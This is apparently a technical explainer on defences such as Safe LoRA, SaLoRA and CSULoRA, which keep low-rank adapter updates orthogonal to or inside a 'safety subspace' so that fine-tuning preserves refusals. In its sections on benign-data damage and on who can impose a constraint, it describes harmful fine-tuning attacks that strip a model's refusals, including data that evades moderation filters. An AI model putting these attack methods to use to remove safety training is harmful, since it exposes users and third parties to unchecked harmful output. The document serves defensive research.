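# Keeping low-rank adapter updates orthogonal to a safety subspace during fine-tuning

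## How fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter weakens safety training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. The company that releases it usually trains it in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Developers often fine-tune the released model, which means training it a little more on their own examples, for a task such as answering medical questions or writing code. Fine-tuning can undo part of the safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

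One family of defences restricts the directions in which the model's weights can move during fine-tuning. These defences compute a safety subspace, a set of directions assumed to carry the safety behaviour, and use it to constrain the update. Some keep the update inside a subspace derived from safety training, while others keep it outside the directions that matter for safety.

### Base and aligned checkpoints

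A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Safety training, or alignment, starts from the base checkpoint and usually combines two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on written examples of good answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. Meta published its Llama 2 checkpoints from before and after this process. For example, Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-chat is its aligned counterpart.

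The two checkpoints have the same shape, so anyone who has both can subtract one from the other, layer by layer. The result, the aligned-minus-base difference V, contains everything that the second phase changed, including the general habit of following instructions as well as the refusals. Several defences build their subspace from V, so they need both checkpoints. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, count this requirement as a weakness, because a user may not have access to the base version of a chat model.

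Experiments also differ in their starting point. Some researchers start with a chat model that its vendor has already aligned, while others align a base model themselves. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aligned a base model with only 1,000 examples for its demonstrations. Results from the two starting points are not directly comparable.

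### The adapter

Full fine-tuning changes every entry of every weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. For an input x the layer now computes

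h = Wx + BAx

so the effective weight matrix is W + BA, and the update is ΔW = BA.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4, which shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

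Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the safety-trained model. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which acts much like a change of learning rate.) After training, the developer can add BA to W and store the sum, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

Every column of BA is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so a rank-8 adapter can shift the layer's 4,096-dimensional output only along combinations of eight directions, whatever the input. It also responds to the input only through the eight rows of A. The defences use this structure, which lets a designer constrain the update on the output side, through B, or on the input side, through A.

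### Subspaces and projectors

The floor of a room is a subspace because adding or stretching arrows that lie on it never produces an arrow that leaves it. The vertical line through one corner of the floor is the floor's orthogonal complement, which contains every arrow at right angles to the whole floor. If a stick has one end fixed at that corner, the shadow it casts on the floor under a light directly overhead is its projection.

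Suppose a stick ends at the point (3, 4, 12), where the last number is the height. Its shadow on the floor ends at (3, 4, 0), and the remaining vertical part is (0, 0, 12). The projector P is the matrix that turns the stick into its shadow. Applying P again leaves the shadow unchanged because it is already on the floor, so PP = P. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, then I − P keeps the vertical part and removes the shadow.

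The same operations work on weight matrices, where the space has thousands of dimensions instead of three. If the columns of a matrix U have length one, are perpendicular to each other and span the subspace, then the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the update ΔW by P to get PΔW replaces each column of the update with its projection onto the subspace.

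To measure the size of a matrix, researchers mostly use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖M‖_F = √(Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²)

This is ordinary length, with the matrix treated as one long list of numbers. Pythagoras's theorem carries over. The stick has length 13, its shadow 5 and its vertical part 12, and 13² = 5² + 12². For an update, likewise,

‖ΔW‖_F² = ‖PΔW‖_F² + ‖(I − P)ΔW‖_F²

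which makes it possible to state what share of an update lies in a given subspace. The light has to come from straight above. A slanting light also gives a matrix with PP = P, but the squared lengths no longer add up.

### How researchers measure the damage

The usual test sends the fine-tuned model a fixed set of harmful prompts and has a judge, generally another language model, mark each response as safe or unsafe. The harmful score is the share marked unsafe. Many papers call the same quantity the attack success rate (ASR), which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write as

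ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ_{x ∈ H} 1[the judge marks the response to x unsafe]

Here θ denotes the model's weights, H is the set of harmful prompts, |H| is the number of prompts in H, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Papers do not name harmfulness metrics consistently. Some report a "harmfulness score" that is an average on a scale from 1 to 5, so a value of 2 does not mean that 2% of responses were harmful. Others count a response as harmful when it lacks a stock refusal phrase. Even percentages are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and judge.

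Task accuracy measures how well the model learned the task the developer fine-tuned it for. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it is the share of problems for which the model's final answer is correct. A harmful score means little without task accuracy, because an adapter that stays at zero preserves every refusal but teaches the model nothing.

The poison ratio, p, is the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, so p = 0 means that all the data is benign. When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a sentiment-classification dataset, the harmful score rose with p but task accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

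### What harmless data does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the benign case in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested it on 330 harmful instructions. The harmfulness rate, the share of responses that GPT-4 graded 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

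The Llama figures come from full fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence for adapters in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained rank-16 adapters for seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five benign datasets, using three random seeds for each pair of model and dataset. They counted refusal as weakened when a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs. Dolly, another general instruction set, did so in 18 of 21, and the programming set Code-Alpaca in 15. Mathematics and medical questions mostly did not weaken refusal, although the mathematics set GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

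The kind of data therefore matters a good deal, and "benign" is a poor guide to the risk. The amount matters too. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started with an attack success rate of 6.2%. After 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and only 2.4% with an adapter. After 5,000 examples, the rate with an adapter rose to 44.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same 5,000 examples raised it only from 7.3% to 9.1%. An adapter seems to slow the loss of refusals, sometimes by a lot, but is not a reliable way to prevent it.

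The mechanism is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its alignment, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. Cao and colleagues tested a version of the forgetting idea with probes. They fitted these simple classifiers to the aligned model's internal activations, then applied them unchanged to each fine-tuned model. At the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, however, the separation shrank, and the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of it.

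Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying the final layer's activations from an aligned model into its fine-tuned version, which recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This suggests that the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives fine-tuning, but the step that turns it into a refusal is damaged. The result gives mild support to the idea of protecting safety by guarding a limited set of directions, though it does not show that any particular method has found the right ones.

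### Before, during or after fine-tuning

A defence can act at three points, the first of which is before fine-tuning. The model's maker can change the alignment process so that later training does less damage, for instance by perturbing the model's internal representations while training it to refuse. The maker has to do this only once, but must anticipate fine-tuning runs that have not happened yet.

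During fine-tuning, the person running the job can change the data or the training procedure to protect the model's safety training. The simplest option is to mix in examples of refusals, but this helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. Another option is to constrain the adapter's direction. Based on how the defences work, Huang and colleagues expect limits on weight drift to help against both harmful and benign data, since both move the weights away from the aligned model. Their survey does not rank the defences by results because the original papers tested them against different attacks and datasets.

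After fine-tuning, a provider can try to repair the finished model. Safe LoRA does this with one-shot projection, which trains the adapter freely and projects its weights once at the end. *Antibody* (2026) points out that other defences may succeed only under certain training settings, while a provider who acts last keeps more control over what it releases. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, argue instead that defences before and after fine-tuning make a poor trade-off between safety and task performance. They are proposing a method that works during training, so their claim needs the direct comparisons that come later.

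### Who can impose a constraint

A training constraint protects a model only if whoever runs the training applies it. Researchers mostly consider fine-tuning services. In the setup Huang and colleagues describe, customers upload data while the provider keeps the weights and controls the training algorithm and its settings, so a malicious customer cannot switch the constraint off.

Such a provider has reason to want more than a data filter. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the researchers' own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples for ten epochs raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

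OpenAI is phasing out this kind of service, however. According to *Deprecations*, its public list of products being retired, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a different service for open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. The customer writes the training loop and the loss function, and the company runs the computation. The customer therefore decides whether to include a penalty in the loss, but the company could in principle still project the weights itself, since the updates happen on its machines.

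An important user of these methods is the well-meaning developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model for a legitimate purpose and wants to keep its refusals. For this developer, a constraint is a precaution against losing them by accident. It does not stop someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers, because that person can train without it. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and five gradient steps to raise Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50%.

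## What it means for an update to be orthogonal to a safety subspace

An update is orthogonal to a safety subspace when it has no component in that subspace. Some defences require this, while others require nearly the reverse, because they treat the directions of past safety training as safe and suppress any part of the update orthogonal to them. Papers on both kinds of defence describe orthogonal projections that preserve alignment, so the two are easy to mistake for versions of one method.

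### Two opposite rules

Suppose P is the projector onto whatever subspace a method has chosen. Any update splits into two perpendicular parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

An inside constraint keeps PΔW and suppresses (I − P)ΔW. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the subspace from the aligned-minus-base difference V and projected trained adapters onto it. They suspected that fine-tuning makes a model less safe when the adapter's direction departs too far from V. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during training by penalizing the part of the update orthogonal to V.

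An outside constraint removes PΔW and keeps (I − P)ΔW. For SaLoRA, Li and colleagues compute the subspace from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts and their safe answers, and prevent the adapter from adding anything in it. They reason that the model needs these features to react to a harmful request, so fine-tuning should not change them. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) describes a softer version based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter the model's output distribution. It identifies directions that are both highly sensitive and linked to refusals, and treats the part of the update along them as dangerous. Methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones, also use outside constraints, but to protect earlier knowledge instead of safety.

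A small example shows how far apart the two rules are. Take a layer with two outputs and let the chosen subspace be the single output direction u = (1, 0). Writing matrices row by row,

P = uuᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and ΔW = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

For the update [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the inside constraint keeps the first row, giving [[1, 2], [0, 0]], and the outside constraint keeps the second, giving [[0, 0], [3, 4]]. The update's squared Frobenius norm is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, with 5 from the first row and 25 from the second. The inside constraint therefore discards five sixths of the squared norm, and the outside constraint discards one sixth.

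Only an update of zero could satisfy both rules as hard constraints on the same subspace. In practice, the subspaces are derived differently, so an update could lie within the subspace of V and still be orthogonal to SaLoRA's features. Good results for one rule therefore do not refute the other. "The safety subspace" has no fixed meaning in this literature, so a reader has to check which subspace each result uses.

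The methods also differ in how strictly they limit the update. SaLoRA uses a hard constraint that makes the forbidden part of the update impossible, whereas AsFT uses a soft penalty that only adds to the loss. Training can still produce the forbidden part under a soft penalty if it improves the fit to the training data by more than the penalty adds. The guarantees derived below hold exactly only for hard constraints.

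### Output directions, input directions and whole matrices

A "direction" can belong to a layer's outputs, to its inputs or to its entire weight matrix.

Multiplying the update on the left by a projector P, which gives PΔW, restricts what the adapter can add to the layer's output. The example used this left projection, with each row of ΔW corresponding to one output. Since ΔW = BA, the projected update is (PB)A, so only B changes and the result still fits in an adapter of the same rank.

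Multiplying on the right, ΔWP, restricts which part of the input the adapter responds to. It gives B(AP), so only A changes. With the input direction q = (1, 0), the same update becomes

ΔWqqᵀ = [[1, 0], [3, 0]]

which is the first column, with 10/30 of the squared norm. An outside constraint on the input side would keep the second column instead, with 20/30.

A method can also use both sides at once. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, take one subspace from the columns of V, for outputs, and another from its rows, for inputs. If P_L and P_R are the two projectors, the update splits into four blocks:

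- P_LΔWP_R, which lies in both subspaces
- P_LΔW(I − P_R), which lies only in the output subspace
- (I − P_L)ΔWP_R, which lies only in the input subspace
- (I − P_L)ΔW(I − P_R), which lies in neither

With u and q as above, these blocks are the entries 1, 2, 3 and 4. CSULoRA keeps the block that lies in both subspaces and shrinks the other three, so it is a graded inside constraint. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues took the two-sided design from OPLoRA, a continual-learning method that applies the outside rule. OPLoRA keeps the update away from the strongest directions of the frozen weights W to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

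The remaining possibility is to flatten the matrix into one long list of numbers. A 4,096-by-4,096 V then becomes a single direction in a space of about 16.8 million dimensions. To project an update onto it, multiply matching entries of V and ΔW, add up the products to get the inner product ⟨V, ΔW⟩, and compute

(⟨V, ΔW⟩ / ‖V‖_F²) V

The result is always a multiple of V, so an inside constraint of this kind leaves one free number per layer, the size of the step along V. A non-zero multiple of V has the same rank as V, so if V has rank above 8, a rank-8 adapter can satisfy the constraint only by being zero. An outside constraint of this kind restricts too little, because it forbids only one direction out of 16.8 million and leaves almost every update nearly unchanged.

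### What a constraint guarantees within one layer

After fine-tuning, a layer computes Wx + ΔWx. Suppose the perpendicular unit columns of U span the protected output subspace, so that P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an output by Uᵀ then lists its coordinates within that subspace. If UᵀΔW = 0, those coordinates are

Uᵀ(Wx + ΔWx) = UᵀWx + UᵀΔWx = UᵀWx

which is exactly what they were before fine-tuning. This holds for every input x, including inputs that nobody thought to test. In the example, the unconstrained update changes the output for x = (1, 1) by (3, 7), and the outside version changes it by (0, 7). The protected first coordinate does not move.

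SaLoRA enforces the condition by passing the adapter's output through a fixed matrix C = I − UUᵀ. Because UᵀC = 0, the product UᵀCBA is zero whatever values B and A take during training.

On the input side the guarantee has a different shape. Run a set of prompts through the original model, record the vectors that enter the layer, and make them the columns of a matrix X. If ΔWX = 0, then

(W + ΔW)X = WX

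so the layer's whole output stays the same on those inputs, and on any linear combination of them. On other inputs the output can change freely. The inputs that an update turns into zero form its null space, and *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2025) constrains this null space in order to limit how much a model forgets. GuardSpace, the training-time method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a null space to protect behaviour on harmful prompts.

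Output protection therefore keeps part of the output unchanged for every input, while input protection keeps the whole output unchanged but only for some inputs. In practice, either can leave the adapter with no effect. Even if input protection uses only a few hundred prompts, they contain many thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and each token supplies its own vector. These vectors can easily span all 4,096 dimensions, in which case only ΔW = 0 satisfies ΔWX = 0. Li and colleagues note the equivalent problem for output protection, where C = 0 would protect the safety features perfectly but make the adapter useless.

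The usual solution is the singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a matrix and ranks them by how much of its squared norm they account for. SaLoRA protects only the top few directions of the outputs on harmful prompts. The guarantee remains exact for those directions, but the rest of the outputs on those prompts, usually the smaller part, is unprotected. A direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ sharply could also rank low, and so go unprotected, if the outputs along it are small.

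The inside constraint gives a much weaker guarantee. If (I − P)ΔW = 0, the layer's outputs outside the subspace of V stay the same, and inside it they can change in any way. In particular, ΔW = −V satisfies the constraint perfectly, and since V = W_aligned − W_base,

W_aligned − V = W_base

The update −V, which completely undoes safety training, lies wholly inside the permitted subspace. A rank-8 adapter cannot reproduce all of −V, because V has a much higher rank, but it can reproduce the eight strongest directions of −V. The algebra of the inside constraint therefore does not protect refusals. The case for the constraint rests on Yang and colleagues' experimental claim that moving the weights along V leaves a model safe over a much longer distance than moving them in harmful directions.

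### From one layer to the whole model

The output guarantee compares a layer before and after fine-tuning on the same input. In a model with dozens of layers, the later ones do not receive the same input, because the earlier ones have changed. If a layer used to receive x and now receives x′, its protected coordinates change by

UᵀWx′ − UᵀWx = UᵀW(x′ − x)

The adapter in this layer contributes nothing to the change. The frozen matrix W carries it in.

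Suppose, for instance, two successive layers both protect their first output coordinate. Fine-tuning changes the first layer's output from (1, 0) to (1, 7), which the constraint allows. If the second layer has frozen weights [[1, 1], [0, 1]], then even with a zero adapter its output changes from (1, 0) to (8, 7), which moves its protected coordinate from 1 to 8.

In the ideal case, input protection carries over better from layer to layer. Suppose every adapted layer satisfies ΔWX = 0, where X contains the inputs that layer originally received on some prompt. The first layer's output is then unchanged, so the second layer receives its original input and its output is unchanged too. The same holds through the last layer, so the model responds to the prompt exactly as before. X must also include the inputs for the answer's tokens, because the model processes its own answer as it generates it.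 This guarantee does not extend to new harmful prompts, whose inputs may fall partly outside the span of X. If a method protects only the strongest directions of X, each layer introduces small errors, which can build up.

Preserving safety features perfectly might not be enough to keep a model safe, because later layers combine them with unprotected features that fine-tuning has changed. A stronger tendency to comply could then outweigh an intact refusal signal. Cao and colleagues found something similar when they probed models fine-tuned without any such defence.

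### What the projection formula computes

Hsu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues define their projector with the same formula:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is the textbook projector onto the column space of V, the set of all combinations of its columns. It is useful when V is tall and thin. If V had 4,096 rows and 8 columns, P would pick out an eight-dimensional subspace. But the attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, so V is square as well. If it also has full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then V has an inverse and

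V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

If V is square and invertible, the projector P is the identity matrix, so PΔW = ΔW for every update. Only the zero update is then orthogonal to the subspace. A constraint that keeps updates inside the subspace has no effect, and a penalty on (I − P)ΔW is zero for every adapter. If V has fewer rows than columns, VᵀV has no inverse, and using the pseudoinverse instead still gives P = I when the rows are independent.

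The difference between two trained matrices nearly always has full rank, because even a direction that training changed slightly counts towards the rank. Yang and colleagues found that V in Llama-2-7B has an effective rank of about 700, out of roughly 4,000. Effective rank gives less weight to directions that changed little, so this suggests that safety training concentrated its changes. The formula, however, treats a barely changed direction the same as the most changed one.

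Flattening V avoids the problem, because VᵀV is then a single number, ‖V‖_F², and the formula becomes the one-direction projection described earlier. Hsu and colleagues do call V a "vector" in a space of weights, but they multiply the update by P from the left, as one does with matrices. They also report that the exact projector takes about 2.2 seconds to compute because of the inverse, whereas inverting a single number takes no noticeable time.

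Truncating V gives a more useful constraint. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) keep only the top k output-side singular vectors of V, the columns of U_k, and project with P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. They test both projecting updates into this subspace and projecting them out of it. A small k restricts updates tightly if they must stay inside the subspace, but only mildly if they must stay outside it. As k approaches the full dimension, P_k approaches the identity. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues choose k for each layer so that the retained directions carry 95% of the squared norm of V.

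Safe LoRA and AsFT take another route in practice. To avoid the slow inverse, both replace the projector with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

This matrix, C, is not a projector. For example, if V = [[0.3, 0], [0, 0.4]], which has Frobenius norm 0.5, then C = [[0.18, 0], [0, 0.32]]. Applying C twice gives CC = [[0.0324, 0], [0, 0.1024]], which is not equal to C. In this example, C shrinks every direction, and it shrinks the weaker direction of V more.

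With this V and the update [[1, 2], [3, 4]] from before, the four readings give four different results.

| Reading | Update that remains | Share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, V as a matrix | [[1, 2], [3, 4]] | 100% |
| Exact formula, V flattened | [[2.28, 0], [0, 3.04]] | 48% |
| Top singular vector only (k = 1) | [[0, 0], [3, 4]] | 83% |
| Substitute C | [[0.18, 0.36], [0.96, 1.28]] | 9% |

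Unlike a projector, the substitute also depends on the size of V. If V were ten times larger, C would be [[1.8, 0], [0, 3.2]] and would enlarge the update. If V is small, C is close to zero and I − C is close to the identity. An inside penalty built from I − C then approaches ‖ΔW‖_F², which penalizes large updates largely regardless of their direction.

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and projecting every adapted layer with C brought it down to 1.055. The share of responses without a refusal phrase returned to its original 3.03%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality marked out of 10, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. A model whose adapter had shrunk to almost nothing would produce the same numbers. One could test whether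 shrinkage alone explains the results by scaling the adapter down by the same amount without changing its direction.

The result for the exact formula is more puzzling, because it lowered the harmfulness score to 1.18 in the same experiment. If V had full rank and the calculation followed the formula, the adapter would have been unchanged and the score would have stayed near 4.66, so something in the calculation must have been different. It may have flattened V, or used an approximate inverse that drops the weak directions. Numerical error could also explain the result, because multiplying V by its transpose squares the ratio between its strongest and weakest directions, which can make the inverse very inaccurate. The equations and timings don't show which explanation is correct, so it remains unclear what the 1.18 measures.

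Part of AsFT's benefit could also come from keeping the update small, because Yang and colleagues give the exact formula but use C in its place for efficiency.

### The premises behind the constraint

For a constraint of this kind to keep a model safe and still let it learn, five things have to be true.

1. **Safety occupies few directions.** Li and colleagues assume this in order to build their projector. The effective rank of about 700 offers some support, but it describes everything that the second phase of training changed, and 700 is still a large number beside the eight directions of a rank-8 adapter.

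2. **The chosen subspace contains those directions.** Safe LoRA and AsFT rely on V to reveal them, although Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top directions of V strengthen useful and harmful updates alike. SaLoRA needs the corresponding assumption about the strongest outputs on harmful prompts.

3. **Respecting the subspace preserves behaviour.** For an outside constraint, this means that protection within single layers has to add up to refusals from the whole model. An inside constraint needs more, since moving backwards along V would undo the safety training.

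4. **The constraint holds throughout training.** A soft penalty has to keep winning against the task loss. A hard constraint holds at every step, but a method usually computes its subspace once, from the original model, and the features that matter may drift elsewhere as training changes the earlier layers.

5. **Enough room remains for the task.** The two rules differ enormously here. If the subspace has 32 of a layer's 4,096 output dimensions, an outside constraint leaves the adapter 4,064 and an inside constraint leaves it 32. An update with no preference for any direction would have, on average, only 0.8% of its squared norm inside. A strict inside constraint would discard the other 99.2%, so it can work only if the task happens to be learnable along the directions that safety training used.

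## Projecting the adapter once after training, and how a constraint during training differs

Safe LoRA edits the adapter after training. It requires only the base and aligned checkpoints, with no safety examples or further training, so a developer can apply it even to an adapter that someone else trained. Training under a constraint searches for the best adapter that satisfies the constraint, whereas Safe LoRA takes the best adapter found without the constraint and applies the constraint afterwards. The two approaches can give quite different results for both task performance and safety.

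### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

The procedure handles each adapted weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V, and compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F, the fast substitute for a projector.
2. Train the adapter on the aligned model in the ordinary way, which gives ΔW = BA.
3. Compute the projected update CΔW.
4. Compare the two updates by their cosine similarity, ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
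5. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues project only the matrices with low similarity because the trained update also contains what the adapter learned about its task. To select these matrices, a user can set a similarity threshold or take the K matrices with the lowest similarity.

With a true projector P, the similarity would equal ‖PΔW‖_F / ‖ΔW‖_F, because ⟨ΔW, PΔW⟩ = ‖PΔW‖_F². A threshold of 0.35 would then select the updates with less than about 12% of their squared norm inside the subspace. With the substitute C, the similarity doesn't generally equal this ratio of norms. In the earlier example, C turned the update [[1, 2], [3, 4]] into [[0.18, 0.36], [0.96, 1.28]], which has a norm only 30% as large, but the cosine similarity between the two is 0.985. Because the test measures the change in direction and ignores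 the loss of size, two nearly identical updates on either side of the threshold can end up with very different sizes.

The base checkpoint may not be essential. Hsu and colleagues also computed V by subtracting the weights of a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples until it stopped refusing, instead of the base model's weights. The results were very close to those with Meta's base model, so a user who has only the chat model could perhaps make the second checkpoint from it.

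### What the projection recovered

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer and tested them on prompts from 11 categories of forbidden use. They defined attack success rate as the share of responses that contain no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The Dialog Summary data contained 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples. Rouge-1 measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary.

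| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate before and after projection | Task score before and after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% → 3.03% | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.67% → 6.67% | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialog Summary | 45.45% → 8.79% | Rouge-1 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% → 6.36% | MT-Bench 5.85 → 5.05 |
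| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialog Summary | 20.61% → 10.30% | Rouge-1 49.37% → 49.04% |
| Gemma | Dialog Summary | 93.33% → 32.42% | Rouge-1 49.95% → 46.49% |

The tests with 100 harmful examples provide little evidence about the method's precision, because Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix in those tests and the model had nothing useful to learn from the data.

Dialog Summary is a better test because the adapter learned something useful from it. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 34% on Rouge-1 before fine-tuning, so the projected adapter kept about 95% of the gain. The attack success rate with the projected adapter was 8.79%, close to the 9.70% after fine-tuning on the summaries alone. A threshold of 0.35 selected seven matrices, about 11% of those the adapter changed. Llama-3 needed about 35%, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker alignment. On Gemma, projection only partly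 restored safety and lowered the task score more.

Adding ten examples of safe answers to the training data, a much simpler defence, did about as well as Safe LoRA on this dataset. It gave an attack success rate of 10.30% on Llama-2 and 8.48% on Llama-3, with almost no loss of Rouge-1. Safe LoRA did clearly better on Alpaca, where ten safe answers among 50,000 examples left the attack success rate at 80%.

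Hsu and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples in the summary data. At 10%, 30% and 50%, the rates were 18.18%, 66.67% and 80.91% without projection, and 12%, 8.79% and 10.30% with it. The number of projected matrices rose from 7 to 18 and then 34. A fixed threshold could have produced that increase, but if the researchers chose the numbers by hand, a provider who did not know the share of harmful examples could not do the same.

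Counting refusal phrases probably exaggerates the harm in some of these tests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 86.67% of Llama-2's responses contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harmfulness of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. If every response without a refusal phrase had scored 5, the average would have been at least 4.4. Counting can also understate the harm, because the list of refusal phrases includes "Hello!", so a harmful answer that starts with that greeting counts as a refusal.

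### The threshold and the size of the update

The threshold τ largely determines what Safe LoRA does, and a good value for one model may not suit another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row and then applied Safe LoRA with τ = 0.5. The average attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3% on Llama-3-8B but rose from 69.6% to 72.4% on Mistral-7B. In a separate Mistral run with one task order, the rate was 77.5% at τ = 0.5 and 50.4% at τ = 1, which projects nearly every matrix. The original Mistral model had a rate of 52.1%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried τ = 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues had used for Llama-2, but it projected so few matrices in their own models that the adapters barely changed.

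Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. In the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, projection raised it from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as a drawback of the method, and it is one for users with harmless questions. But the original Llama-3-8B refused 72.4% of the same prompts, so projection moved the model back towards its original behaviour on both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing part of the adapter in any direction might have a similar effect.

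A fair test of the direction must therefore control for size. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Their version of Safe LoRA scales VVᵀ by the largest squared singular value of V instead of its Frobenius norm. Projecting every matrix left between 8% and 17% of the update's norm. For the control, they shrank each matrix's update to the same norm but kept its direction.

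When the adapter covered all the main matrices, projection restored refusals on 88% to 96% of harmful prompts, compared with 48% to 78% for shrinking alone. When it covered only attention, projection restored 80% to 94% and shrinking 28% to 70%. Shrinking therefore accounts for much of the repair, but the direction of V also contributes. Projection's advantage disappeared on attacks that Lee and colleagues designed to be harder to repair, where both methods brought refusals back to more than 90%.

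### CSULoRA's graded correction

CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues published in May 2026, also edits a finished adapter but has no threshold. Of the four blocks described earlier, it keeps the one that lies in both subspaces of V and shrinks the other three. To decide by how much, it looks for a new update M that stays close to the trained one while making these three blocks small:

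minimise ½‖M − ΔW‖_F² + ½ Σ_b λ_b ‖M_b‖_F²

Here b runs over the three less aligned blocks, M_b is the part of M in block b, and λ_b sets how strongly the method penalizes that block. The blocks are perpendicular to each other, so each one has its own separate solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives M_b − ΔW_b + λ_b M_b = 0, and therefore

M_b = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

The penalties come from the update itself. If E_b is the squared norm of block b, E_both is the squared norm of the block that lies in both subspaces, and E_total is the squared norm of the whole update, then

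λ_b = E_b / E_ref, where E_ref = E_both + 0.05 E_total

The second term keeps E_ref from becoming zero when nothing lies in both subspaces.

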